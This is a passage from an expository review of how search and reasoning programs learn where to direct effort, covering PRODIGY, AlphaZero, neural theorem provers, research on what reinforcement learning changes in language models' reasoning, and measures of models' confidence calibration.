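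Zito-Wolf was puzzled that the gain was not larger. If good rules cut the number of options at each step, the time saved should grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and Minton's graphs did not show this. *A Reply to Zito-Wolf's Book Review of Learning Search Control Knowledge* (Minton, 1991) attributes this to a time limit. The planner without rules often hit the limit on large problems, and the experiment recorded the limit instead of the much longer time the planner would have needed. The measured speedup therefore understates how much the rules helped on the hardest problems.

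Gratch and DeJong (1992) make a more serious criticism in *COMPOSER*. To calculate utility, PRODIGY used a single example to estimate how much time each rule saved, and it treated the rules as independent. If two rules remove the same dead end, both get credit for the time saved, though the second only adds the time needed to test it. Gratch and DeJong found that PRODIGY could learn a set of rules that made the planner up to ten times slower than it was before learning.

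Gratch and DeJong's own program, COMPOSER, evaluates a candidate rule without applying it. While solving practice problems, it records which parts of the search the rule would have avoided and how long the rule took to test. It adopts the rule only once the average benefit is statistically reliable. It then starts measuring the remaining candidates afresh, because the new rule may already provide the same benefits. COMPOSER did better than the other methods in all three domains tested. In one domain it correctly adopted no rules, since those PRODIGY had chosen there did harm. A rival method with stricter guarantees adopted nothing within 100 training problems in any domain, because it needed far more evidence.

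PRODIGY is only weak evidence that judgement comes from experience. Etzioni's *STATIC* describes a program that derives control rules from the domain description without using any solved problems. On Minton's test domains, it found its rules 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY did, and they sped up the planner by up to three times as much as PRODIGY's rules. Veloso and colleagues add that some rules still require examples. But PRODIGY could learn only what already followed from its descriptions of the domain and of itself, so its experience mostly helped it select which consequences to store as rules.

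### How AlphaZero chooses what to examine

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which was trained on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It started with the rules of each game and no strategy. Its neural network takes a position and gives each move a probability, which represents how promising the move looks before any search. The network also produces a value between −1 and 1, which estimates the result of the game from that position.

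The search builds a tree of positions through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates the new position, and the program uses that value to update the averages of all the moves on the path, reversing the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. At every position along the way, the program picks the move with the highest score, which *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) writes as

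score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √(total visits) / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

*Q*(*a*) is the average value that earlier simulations found after move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* sets the weight of the second term, a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few visits. The made-up example below uses *c* = 1 and a total of 100 visits.

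| Move | Average value | Network's probability | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 75 | 0.079 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 20 | 0.167 | 0.217 |
| C | −0.30 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.083 | −0.217 |

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation examines B, because the network gives B a high probability and the search has visited it only 20 times. If seven more visits leave B's average unchanged, its bonus shrinks enough for A to lead again. C would need a run of much better results before the search visited it often. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) notes that the older formula this one is based on has no learned probability, so its bonus depends only on how often the search has tried each move.

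In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, then chose a move at random, with probability proportional to its visits. After the game, every position became a training example with two targets. Training adjusted the network's value towards the game's result, and its move probabilities towards each move's share of the search's visits. If the network had given B a probability of 0.35 and the search spent 60% of its visits on B, training would raise B's probability in similar positions. The next search would then start with better guesses and produce better targets.

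The cycle works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network that guides it. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) attributes this to visits concentrating on the moves with the highest values. If the network gives a good move almost no probability, however, the search hardly visits it and the mistake goes uncorrected. To reduce this risk, Silver and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search during training.

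However, people wrote the scoring formula and decided how long AlphaZero would search. The program learned which moves were worth searching, but it did not learn to stop when further simulations were unlikely to change its choice.

### Fewer positions, but better chosen

In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second. Its opponent Stockfish, a champion program that used alpha-beta search and an evaluation formula built on human chess knowledge, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. In a later match of 1,000 games, with three hours per player and 15 extra seconds per move, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six, examining about 60,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). chess24 reported that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined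 one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. It lost with a thirtieth of the time.

These figures show that a program can replace a great deal of search with learned knowledge. They are a poorer measure of the computation involved, because AlphaZero's network did far more calculation on each position than Stockfish's formula did, and it ran on specialised chips that are hard to compare with ordinary processors. The two programs also differed both in how they chose which positions to search and in how they evaluated them, so part of AlphaZero's advantage may have come from its evaluation.

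Stockfish has since adopted a small, fast neural network for judging positions and kept its alpha-beta search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 Elo ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. A lead of 208 points corresponds to an expected score of about 77%. The best chess program therefore examines huge numbers of positions and judges each with a neural network, and AlphaZero's victory is evidence only about the programs of 2017.

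### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess using learned judgement alone, without search. They took 10 million games between people on the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, which gave about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and chooses the one with the highest rating.

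The search-free network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorisation cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions the network never saw in training. Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another search-free network that recognised a fortress, a position the weaker side can hold indefinitely, and found the only move that kept the draw. A player who knows the pattern can recognise such positions at once, without the long calculation they seem to require.

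Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without their search. The ratings below come from that tournament.

| Program | Move probabilities only | Value estimates only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

With 400 simulations, AlphaZero and Leela were each rated more than 400 points above the better of their two search-free versions. A player with that lead would be expected to win over 90% of the available game points, so search helped a lot even when the learned judgement was good. But better judgement can also make up for missing search. Using its value estimates alone, Leela came within about 50 rating points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, though Leela's network was also newer.

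The search-free player in this experiment still owes its skill to search. Stockfish used the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing to produce the training data, and the network learned to approximate the results. The network scored slightly lower in the tournament than Stockfish, which scored 2711 with a twentieth of a second for each legal move. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that their networks cannot fully learn what Stockfish's search produces. Training moved most of the search to an earlier time, so that computing done once serves every game the network plays.

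### Finding proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language, much as the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal. In Lean, the most widely used proof assistant in AI research, a proof consists of commands called tactics. A tactic might apply a known theorem or start an argument by induction, and it replaces the current goal with new ones that are ideally easier. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

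A tactic may contain any expression a mathematician could write, so the network has to generate candidate tactics as well as evaluate them. Some tactics also split a goal into several, all of which need a proof.

Many steps also depend on finding the right lemma, a proved result that helps with the current goal. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains more than 200,000 theorems. In 2023 Kaiyu Yang and colleagues released LeanDojo, which includes a prover that learns to choose among them. One network turns the current goal and every available lemma into lists of numbers, and training moves each goal closer to the lemmas that people used to prove it and further from others. The prover retrieves the 100 closest lemmas and passes them to a second network, which writes the next tactic. It proved 51.2% of the test theorems, against 47.6% for a version without retrieval. On theorems whose proofs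 needed at least one lemma that no training proof had used, the figures fell to 26.3% and 23.2%.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) applies AlphaZero's selection formula to tactics, the possible next steps in a proof. Because one tactic can produce several goals, the program values it by multiplying the estimated chances of proving each of them. Two goals with a chance of 0.5 each give a value of 0.25, so a tactic that leaves a single goal with a chance of 0.4 is the better choice. The formula worked best in the formal languages Lean and Metamath, but on a collection of equations, a rule that kept the search closer to the network's own ranking of tactics did better.

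AlphaProof is the best-documented system that learned where to search on a large scale. Google DeepMind described it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). It uses a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's, guided by a network that proposes tactics and estimates how much work remains. For training, the team used a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into tens of millions of Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, Lean checked the results, and the network trained on the successful attempts. Mistranslated problems were still useful, since an altered statement can be just as good an exercise, and a false one can be disproved.

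For very hard problems, AlphaProof trains again before it answers. It generates many variants of the problem, including simpler and more general ones, and learns from the proofs it finds for them. This uses extra computation to improve how AlphaProof searches for a proof of that particular problem, rather than to run a longer search without further training.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

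A system with mediocre judgement might prove the same theorem as one with excellent judgement if it has more computing power, so a finished proof does not show how much each contributed. To measure the contribution of judgement, a developer would have to run the same system on the same computing budget with and without its learned preferences, as Ruoss and colleagues did for search in chess. Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's search method and training procedure in detail, so other researchers can at least see which decisions the system learned and which ones its designers made.

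### What exact rules and cheap checks contribute

PRODIGY, AlphaZero and AlphaProof all learned in domains with exact rules, where a program can easily check whether an attempt has succeeded. AlphaZero shows why this check matters. Its network learns move probabilities from the program's own search, which in turn relies on the network's value estimates. The result of the game is the only outside correction. Without it, the network and the search could reinforce each other's errors, and the network's predictions would become more confident without the program playing any better.

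A quick check also makes enormous amounts of practice possible. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. A person who spent one minute judging each game would need more than 80 years without a break. Each game produces only one result but a separate search for every position, so information about results is still scarce compared with information from searches.

Exact rules also help during the search. AlphaZero can compute exactly which position follows from each move, so looking ten moves ahead introduces no errors about what the board will look like. Its value estimates can still be wrong, but Silver and colleagues suggest that these errors tend to cancel out when averaged over many positions. This works when the errors point in different directions. If the network misjudges every position of a certain kind in the same way, averaging preserves the error, and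 if it overrates them, the search may steer towards them. Losses eventually reveal such errors in a game, but a scientist choosing a line of research may wait years for a comparable correction.

What AlphaZero learned in one game also did not carry over to another. DeepMind used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each. In their 2018 account, Silver and colleagues say that AI systems often fail at "even slightly modified tasks" and call flexibility a major challenge. The drop in LeanDojo's results on unfamiliar lemmas and the chess master's ordinary memory for random boards also suggest that skill learned on familiar material may not transfer.

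AlphaZero is strong evidence for the third premise of the argument from experts. It shows that experience alone can teach a program where to look, without human examples. This narrows but does not refute the objection of Johnson and colleagues, who doubt that experience alone can teach metacognition. The patterns in AlphaZero's network correspond to what they call object-level strategies, which they agree experience can teach. AlphaZero's designers supplied the part that manages the search, including how long it lasts. The fourth premise, that machines can have the right kind of experience, is true of games and formal proofs almost by definition. Success there gives little reason to expect success where nobody can write down the rules or check an answer quickly.

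### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge, usually by a wide margin. Researchers kept building their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. This helped at first, but the programs stopped improving, and simpler approaches that could use more computation overtook them. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

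The essay supports learning how to direct a search instead of writing the rules by hand. AlphaZero fits this view well, since its opponents in chess and shogi relied on evaluation methods that experts had refined for decades. PRODIGY fits less well because, although it learned its rules, people decided which kinds of success and failure it should explain, supplied a complete theory of each domain and added special knowledge to keep the rules short.

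Sutton's lesson is a clearer guide to where the content of a separate part for control should come from than to whether that part should exist. A designer who builds a module for "deciding what is relevant" has to decide what goes into it, and Sutton would expect the designer's understanding to become a limit. AlphaZero's move probabilities and value estimates come from a single network trained on the same games, which suggests that choosing where to look and judging what is good don't require separate parts. But LeanDojo's lemma selector is a separate network, and it helped. AlphaZero's scoring formula is also a separate part, designed by people, and the simulations it directs added hundreds of points to what the network could do alone.

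Stockfish, the highest-rated chess program in 2026, still uses many rules that people invented for deciding which moves to examine less deeply. Its developers test proposed changes to the search over thousands of games, and normally accept a change only when the results pass a statistical test, much as COMPOSER did with its candidate rules in 1992.

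## What reinforcement learning teaches a model about directing its reasoning

Unlike AlphaZero, a reasoning model has no program written by its designers to direct its search. It checks results and abandons failing approaches in the text it writes, so what directs its search is a tendency to write certain things at certain points. Reinforcement learning can change those tendencies even when the reward depends almost entirely on the final answer. Researchers disagree about whether it also gives a model abilities that the base model lacked.

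### How a reward for the answer changes the steps

The clearest public example is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained before R1. DeepSeek started from a base model and used only RL, with no worked solutions to imitate. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of both models, it rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.

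R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares these responses with one another and gives each one a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three of the correct responses and three of the wrong ones include a check of an earlier step, the advantages of those six responses add up to 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about 3.5, and the model will check more often. If only one correct response and three wrong ones include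 a check, checking is equally common among correct and wrong responses, and the total is zero.

The method therefore doesn't need anyone to label the useful steps, but it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method also gives every token in a correct response the same credit, including tokens that contributed nothing.

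During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Choosing the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew much longer, with more reflection and more attempts at alternative solutions, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common. Some of the improvement came from letting the model write more, as accuracy and response length both jumped when the team doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens late in training.

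In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) examined how a model's habits before RL affect how much it improves. They studied verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and backward chaining (working back from the goal). Models that already tended to do these things improved more under RL. A small amount of extra training in the same behaviours led to large gains in models that had lacked them. Because the team added the behaviours deliberately, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. The result is also consistent with how GRPO works, since it can't strengthen backtracking in a model that never backtracks. Gandhi and colleagues expect the behaviours that RL strengthens to depend heavily on the task.

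### What many attempts reveal about the base model

If RL can only strengthen what a model already does, the base model should be able to solve the same problems as the trained model, just less often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Pass@1 is average accuracy. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 15% for 16 attempts and 92% for 256.

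An RL-trained model can score higher than its base model on a single attempt but lower when both get many attempts. For example, on a test of two problems, the base model might solve each 2% of the time, while the RL-trained model solves one 60% of the time and never solves the other. On a single attempt, the RL-trained model averages 30% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model has about a 99% chance of solving each problem, while the RL-trained model still solves only one of the two.

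In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the RL-trained versions solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version did at 128 attempts. In the team's own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

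A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 of these, and at least one chain was sound for 24 of them. The RL-trained model did no better, with sound chains for 23 out of 25. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

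Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL-trained models' reasoning paths already existed in the base models. They found that the base model was quite likely to write the RL-trained model's solutions, but they measured this for only two competition problems, so the evidence for their conclusion is limited. They also left open whether much longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

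Even if the conclusion holds, it weakens the case for learned judgement less than it seems to. A model that finds the right path once in 200 attempts has that path available but cannot pick it out. The chess masters in de Groot's study were good at picking out the right path, and on this evidence RL improves the same skill.

### Evidence of new strategies

Other experiments suggest that RL can teach a model to do things its base model cannot. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) discusses two such experiments from 2025. In ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with RL for much longer than usual and argued that it learned to solve problems its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Lifan Yuan and colleagues used an artificial task to show that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has, such as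 applying one function to the result of another. Both teams started from large pretrained models, and Abdulsalam and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell new combinations of skills from ones learned in pretraining.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 than the base model for three model families. However, the method adds guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, then uses RL to consolidate what it has learned. The teacher may therefore be the reason the model can solve a wider range of problems. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained to imitate a stronger model's chains of reasoning can solve more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

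Abdulsalam and colleagues built a small artificial language and trained a model on it from scratch, so they knew what the model had seen in pretraining. Each of the language's 20 letters can expand into one or more longer strings, and each string contracts back to a single letter. In pretraining, the model saw chains of single expansions and contractions. In RL, it had to contract a long string to one target letter, and it earned a reward only for finishing on that letter in the right format. The harder problems were too long to solve one contraction at a time within the 256-token limit.

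On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts by using shortcuts. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model learned to go straight from "bae" to "a". Because the team knew every rule of the language, they could check each step and confirm that the shortcuts were valid. At first, RL mostly made the model better at single contractions. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single contractions by about round 12,500.

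The comparison with failed attempts was important. A model trained to copy only its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then stalled, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. This training copies any invalid step in a lucky success, whereas GRPO makes a step less common if it appears more often in failures than in successes.

The pretraining data also mattered. Shortcuts emerged early and in large numbers only if it had contained runs of several contractions in a row. A model that had seen contractions just as often, but more scattered, learned few shortcuts.

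The team then tried a similar task, simplifying logic circuits, with the pretrained language model Qwen3-4B. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time. Even with 1,024 attempts, it rarely solved circuits too long for that method. After RL, with only 16 attempts each, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a kind of simplification that nobody had demonstrated and training had never required.

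These are real additions to what the models could do within their token limits. But the limits were part of the design, and with more room the starting models might have solved many of these problems without the shortcuts. The shortcuts are also object-level skills, closer to the chunks that Chase and Simon found in chess players (a comparison Abdulsalam and colleagues make) than to decisions about when to check or change course.

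### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate having a skill from knowing when to use it. They built a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model influences only what kind of step comes next.

To build it, they recorded the reasoning model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) for each sentence of its chains. They sorted the sentences into between 5 and 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they searched for a direction in the base model's activity that, when added, makes the model produce that kind of step. During a test, the two models run side by side. If the models would write the same next token, the base model continues. If not, a classifier uses the reasoning model's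 activity to pick a category and adds the matching direction to the base model's activity.

On three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, on average, for four models trained with RL alone. For four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, it closed only 11%. The RL hybrids received a push on only about 5% to 12% of their tokens.

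Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training rewards. RL scores a model's own attempts, so it favours steps the model can already take. Imitation trains the model on a teacher's text, which may contain kinds of steps the model does not know. A comparison of two reasoning models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base supports this. On one benchmark both scored above 95%, but the hybrid closed 60% of the gap for the RL-trained model and 15% for the one trained by imitation.

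Control experiments showed that the choice of step matters. For two of the RL-trained models, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on two of the benchmarks, compared with 20% to 28% when the category was chosen at random. When the team intervened at random positions instead, the larger model closed 28% of the gap, but the smaller one did worse than its base model.

The 76% average covers uneven results, which weaken the claim in the paper's title. For the two larger RL-trained models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the hybrid closed about 90% of the gap on easy school problems but only 49% to 60% on the two harder sets. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from something other than the timing of familiar kinds of step, unless the method falls short. Venhoff and colleagues concede that a poor search for directions may partly explain the low scores of the imitation-trained models.

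### Borrowing a few tokens

A second experiment replaced individual words. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared the small base model Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained using GRPO. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, RL raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

They then generated text with the base model, using the RL-trained model's token only where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The mixture scored 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 120 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 77% to 109%. On an easier benchmark, the same procedure recovered at least 86% of the gain for this pair of models and two others.

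Borrowing 4% of the tokens changes more than 4% of the text, because each borrowed token alters everything the base model writes after it. Responses from the mixture averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL-trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the word the RL-trained model usually begins with. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this word alone. They also tested a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section immediately after a formula. The RL-trained model writes "Wait" about six times per response, while the base model hardly ever does.

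| What the base model was made to do | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| Begin with "Alright" and use its own favourite token at each disagreement | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Borrow the RL-trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48% | 20.83% |
| *RL-trained model, for comparison* | 19.32% | 40.00% |

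A single opening word recovered 35% of the gain. It probably cues the base model to continue in the style of text that usually follows such a word. The later tokens borrowed from the RL-trained model added another 5.2 percentage points, more than half of the gain. Most of that came from the specific tokens borrowed, since the base model's own most likely tokens at the same positions added only 1.5 points.

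One rule for inserting "Wait" into a model's reasoning cut accuracy by more than half. Another rule inserted the word whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. But a well-placed "Wait" can help. In one successful response, it came just after the sum 404 + 405 = 809, and a check for double counting followed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong, instead of teaching it to reflect all the time. They tested only simple rules, so a learned rule for placing the word might do better.

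The paper also tests whether a sampling method that exaggerates the base model's existing preferences can produce the gain without the RL-trained model. This helped a little on the easier benchmark but brought no consistent gain on AIME. RL therefore seems to do more than strengthen the preferences the base model already had.

A separate run with several hundred attempts per problem reproduced the crossing that Yue and colleagues had found, but the mixture escaped it.

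| Attempts | Base model | RL-trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.26% | 19.77% | 18.98% |
| 16 | 31.02% | 39.41% | 41.69% |
| 64 | 43.29% | 51.85% | 54.73% |
| 256 | 61.64% | 61.40% | 67.50% |

At 256 attempts, the mixture's lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The comparison also favors the mixture, which uses more computation per attempt because it runs both models for every token. Variety seems to explain part of the result. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the mixture 9.7 and the RL-trained model 3.2. The benefit came from combining the models within a response, since choosing one at random for each whole response, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, solved only 61.45%.

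### Control or knowledge

The small number of changed tokens is consistent with the view that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills the base model already has, but it does not establish this. The borrowed tokens could also supply knowledge about the problem itself. A single borrowed digit can correct a calculation, and the mixture borrowed about 250 tokens per response. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only about ten yes-or-no choices to specify.

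Zhang and colleagues' own count supports the same conclusion. They examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text, about 75% were ordinary content words, 2.2% were numbers, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses such as "Wait" and similar signs of reflection. Many of the content words were paraphrases, and nobody has yet separated the changes that redirect the reasoning from those that supply a fact or a better step.

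Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid is a stricter test, because a push towards "check this" can hardly contain the answer. With that restriction, the larger models recovered only about half of the gain on harder problems. That leaves a substantial role for learned control, but also room for object-level skill of the kind Abdulsalam and colleagues saw their models acquire. The balance probably depends on the task. A base model that already knows the steps has little left to learn except when to take them, although a tight budget can force it to find shorter ones.

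Better control can also make a model miss solutions. In the first section's search calculation, a searcher who keeps few options saves a lot of work but sometimes discards the solution. RL does something similar when it concentrates a model's attempts on the approaches that have worked best. Whether this matters depends on how the model will be used. The RL-trained model is better for someone who wants one answer, but a system such as AlphaProof, which can check thousands of attempts automatically, gains more from variety.

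The narrowing results partly from what developers choose to reward. Standard RL scores each response separately, so a response gets no extra reward for trying a different method. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) instead scores groups of responses, multiplying their average reward by a measure of how varied their strategies are. Another language model sorts the responses by strategy. Even a wrong answer can therefore be rewarded if it adds a new strategy to a group that also contains correct answers. On mathematics tests, the method improved pass@k by up to 20%. Like the result with borrowed tokens, this suggests that a model can gain accuracy while losing less variety than it does under standard RL.

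### Problems without a checkable answer

All this training uses problems whose answers a program can check. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) studied how models reason about other kinds of problems. They analysed 192,212 chains of reasoning from 18 models and used another model to mark where each of 28 elements appeared, such as checking a step, setting goals or judging one's own knowledge. For comparison, they recorded people thinking aloud about 30 problems that models also solved.

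The problems ranged from well-structured ones, with a clear goal and a known method, to ill-structured ones such as dilemmas. People kept track of their goals and the limits of their knowledge slightly more on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones. The models did both less on ill-structured problems, and did much less checking. Li and colleagues suggest that models have learned to check on the kinds of problems where their answers could be verified during training. That is plausible, but their data cannot isolate the effect of RL, because six of the 16 text models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

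On problems that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, the models most often began by reasoning forward from the given facts, as they did in 45% of their reasoning chains. The pattern most associated with success began by picking out the relevant features of the problem. Wrong chains were nearly as coherent as right ones, whereas people's reasoning became noticeably less coherent when it failed. A reader who judges a model's reasoning by its coherence may therefore miss the failure.

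The team tested whether models could use a better pattern if given one. They turned the most successful sequence for each type of problem into written instructions and put them before the question. For a dilemma, the instructions were to identify the conflicting positions, generate possible resolutions and trace the consequences of each. The instructions raised the average accuracy of the five most accurate of the 15 models by 9.7 percentage points across the ill-structured problems, and by 18.8 points on dilemmas alone. The middle five barely changed overall, and the five weakest lost 3.6 points. Li and colleagues think that following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding, and that this distraction hurts a weak model more than the plan helps it.

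Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions and also the reference answers that a judge model used to grade problems with no checkable solution. Some of the gains on ill-structured problems may therefore mean only that the guided answers looked more like Claude's.

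## Knowing when to stop, try again or look something up

A model that has reached an answer can stop, try again or look for more information. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, so the model needs a good estimate of its own accuracy (monitoring) and has to act on that estimate (metacognitive control).

### How researchers measure monitoring

The simplest test is to ask a model how confident it is, as a percentage. The ratings are calibrated if they match accuracy, so about 80% of the answers rated at 80% are right. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar ratings.

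A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a rating of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure sensitivity, which is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation scores 1, and the model that always states 70% scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

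AUROC also depends on how hard the task is. For example, an ideal observer might choose between two options using noisy evidence, with confidence that exactly reflects the strength of that evidence. If the task is hard enough that the observer is right 69% of the time, the AUROC is 0.66. On an easier task, where the observer is right 84% of the time, the AUROC is 0.80, even though the observer's self-monitoring is ideal in both cases.

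Psychologists allow for this with a ratio, meta-d′/d′. d′ measures how well someone can tell the two options apart, and is 1 for the harder task in the example and 2 for the easier one. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A model that is right 84% of the time, but whose ratings have an AUROC of 0.66, has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1, which gives a ratio of 0.5. Liu, Gani and colleagues explain in their July 2026 survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that a ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the information behind the answers. A lower ratio means that some of that information is lost, and a higher ratio means that confidence draws on information the answers did not use.

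The choice of measure can change how models rank. In one comparison that the survey cites, AUROC and the ratio ranked the models in opposite orders. The ratio is also harder to apply, because it was designed for tasks with a fixed set of options and the survey found no work extending it to open-ended answers.

### What is known about language models

Liu and colleagues conclude that language models generally have weak to moderate sensitivity. The evidence on calibration is mixed. Smaller models are usually overconfident on any task and larger ones mainly on hard tasks, but in one study models tended to be underconfident on a coaching task. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes both people and language models as modestly sensitive and overconfident when they state their confidence as a percentage.

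Some of the weakness comes from how researchers ask models to rate their confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, more than 75% of the ratings fall on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gives better results. Studies that used such ratings found ratios between about 0.62 and 0.92. A separate study calculated confidence from the models' token probabilities instead and found ratios between about 0.85 and 1.05. The two sets of models differed, but the gap suggests that a model's stated confidence leaves out some of the information in its token probabilities.

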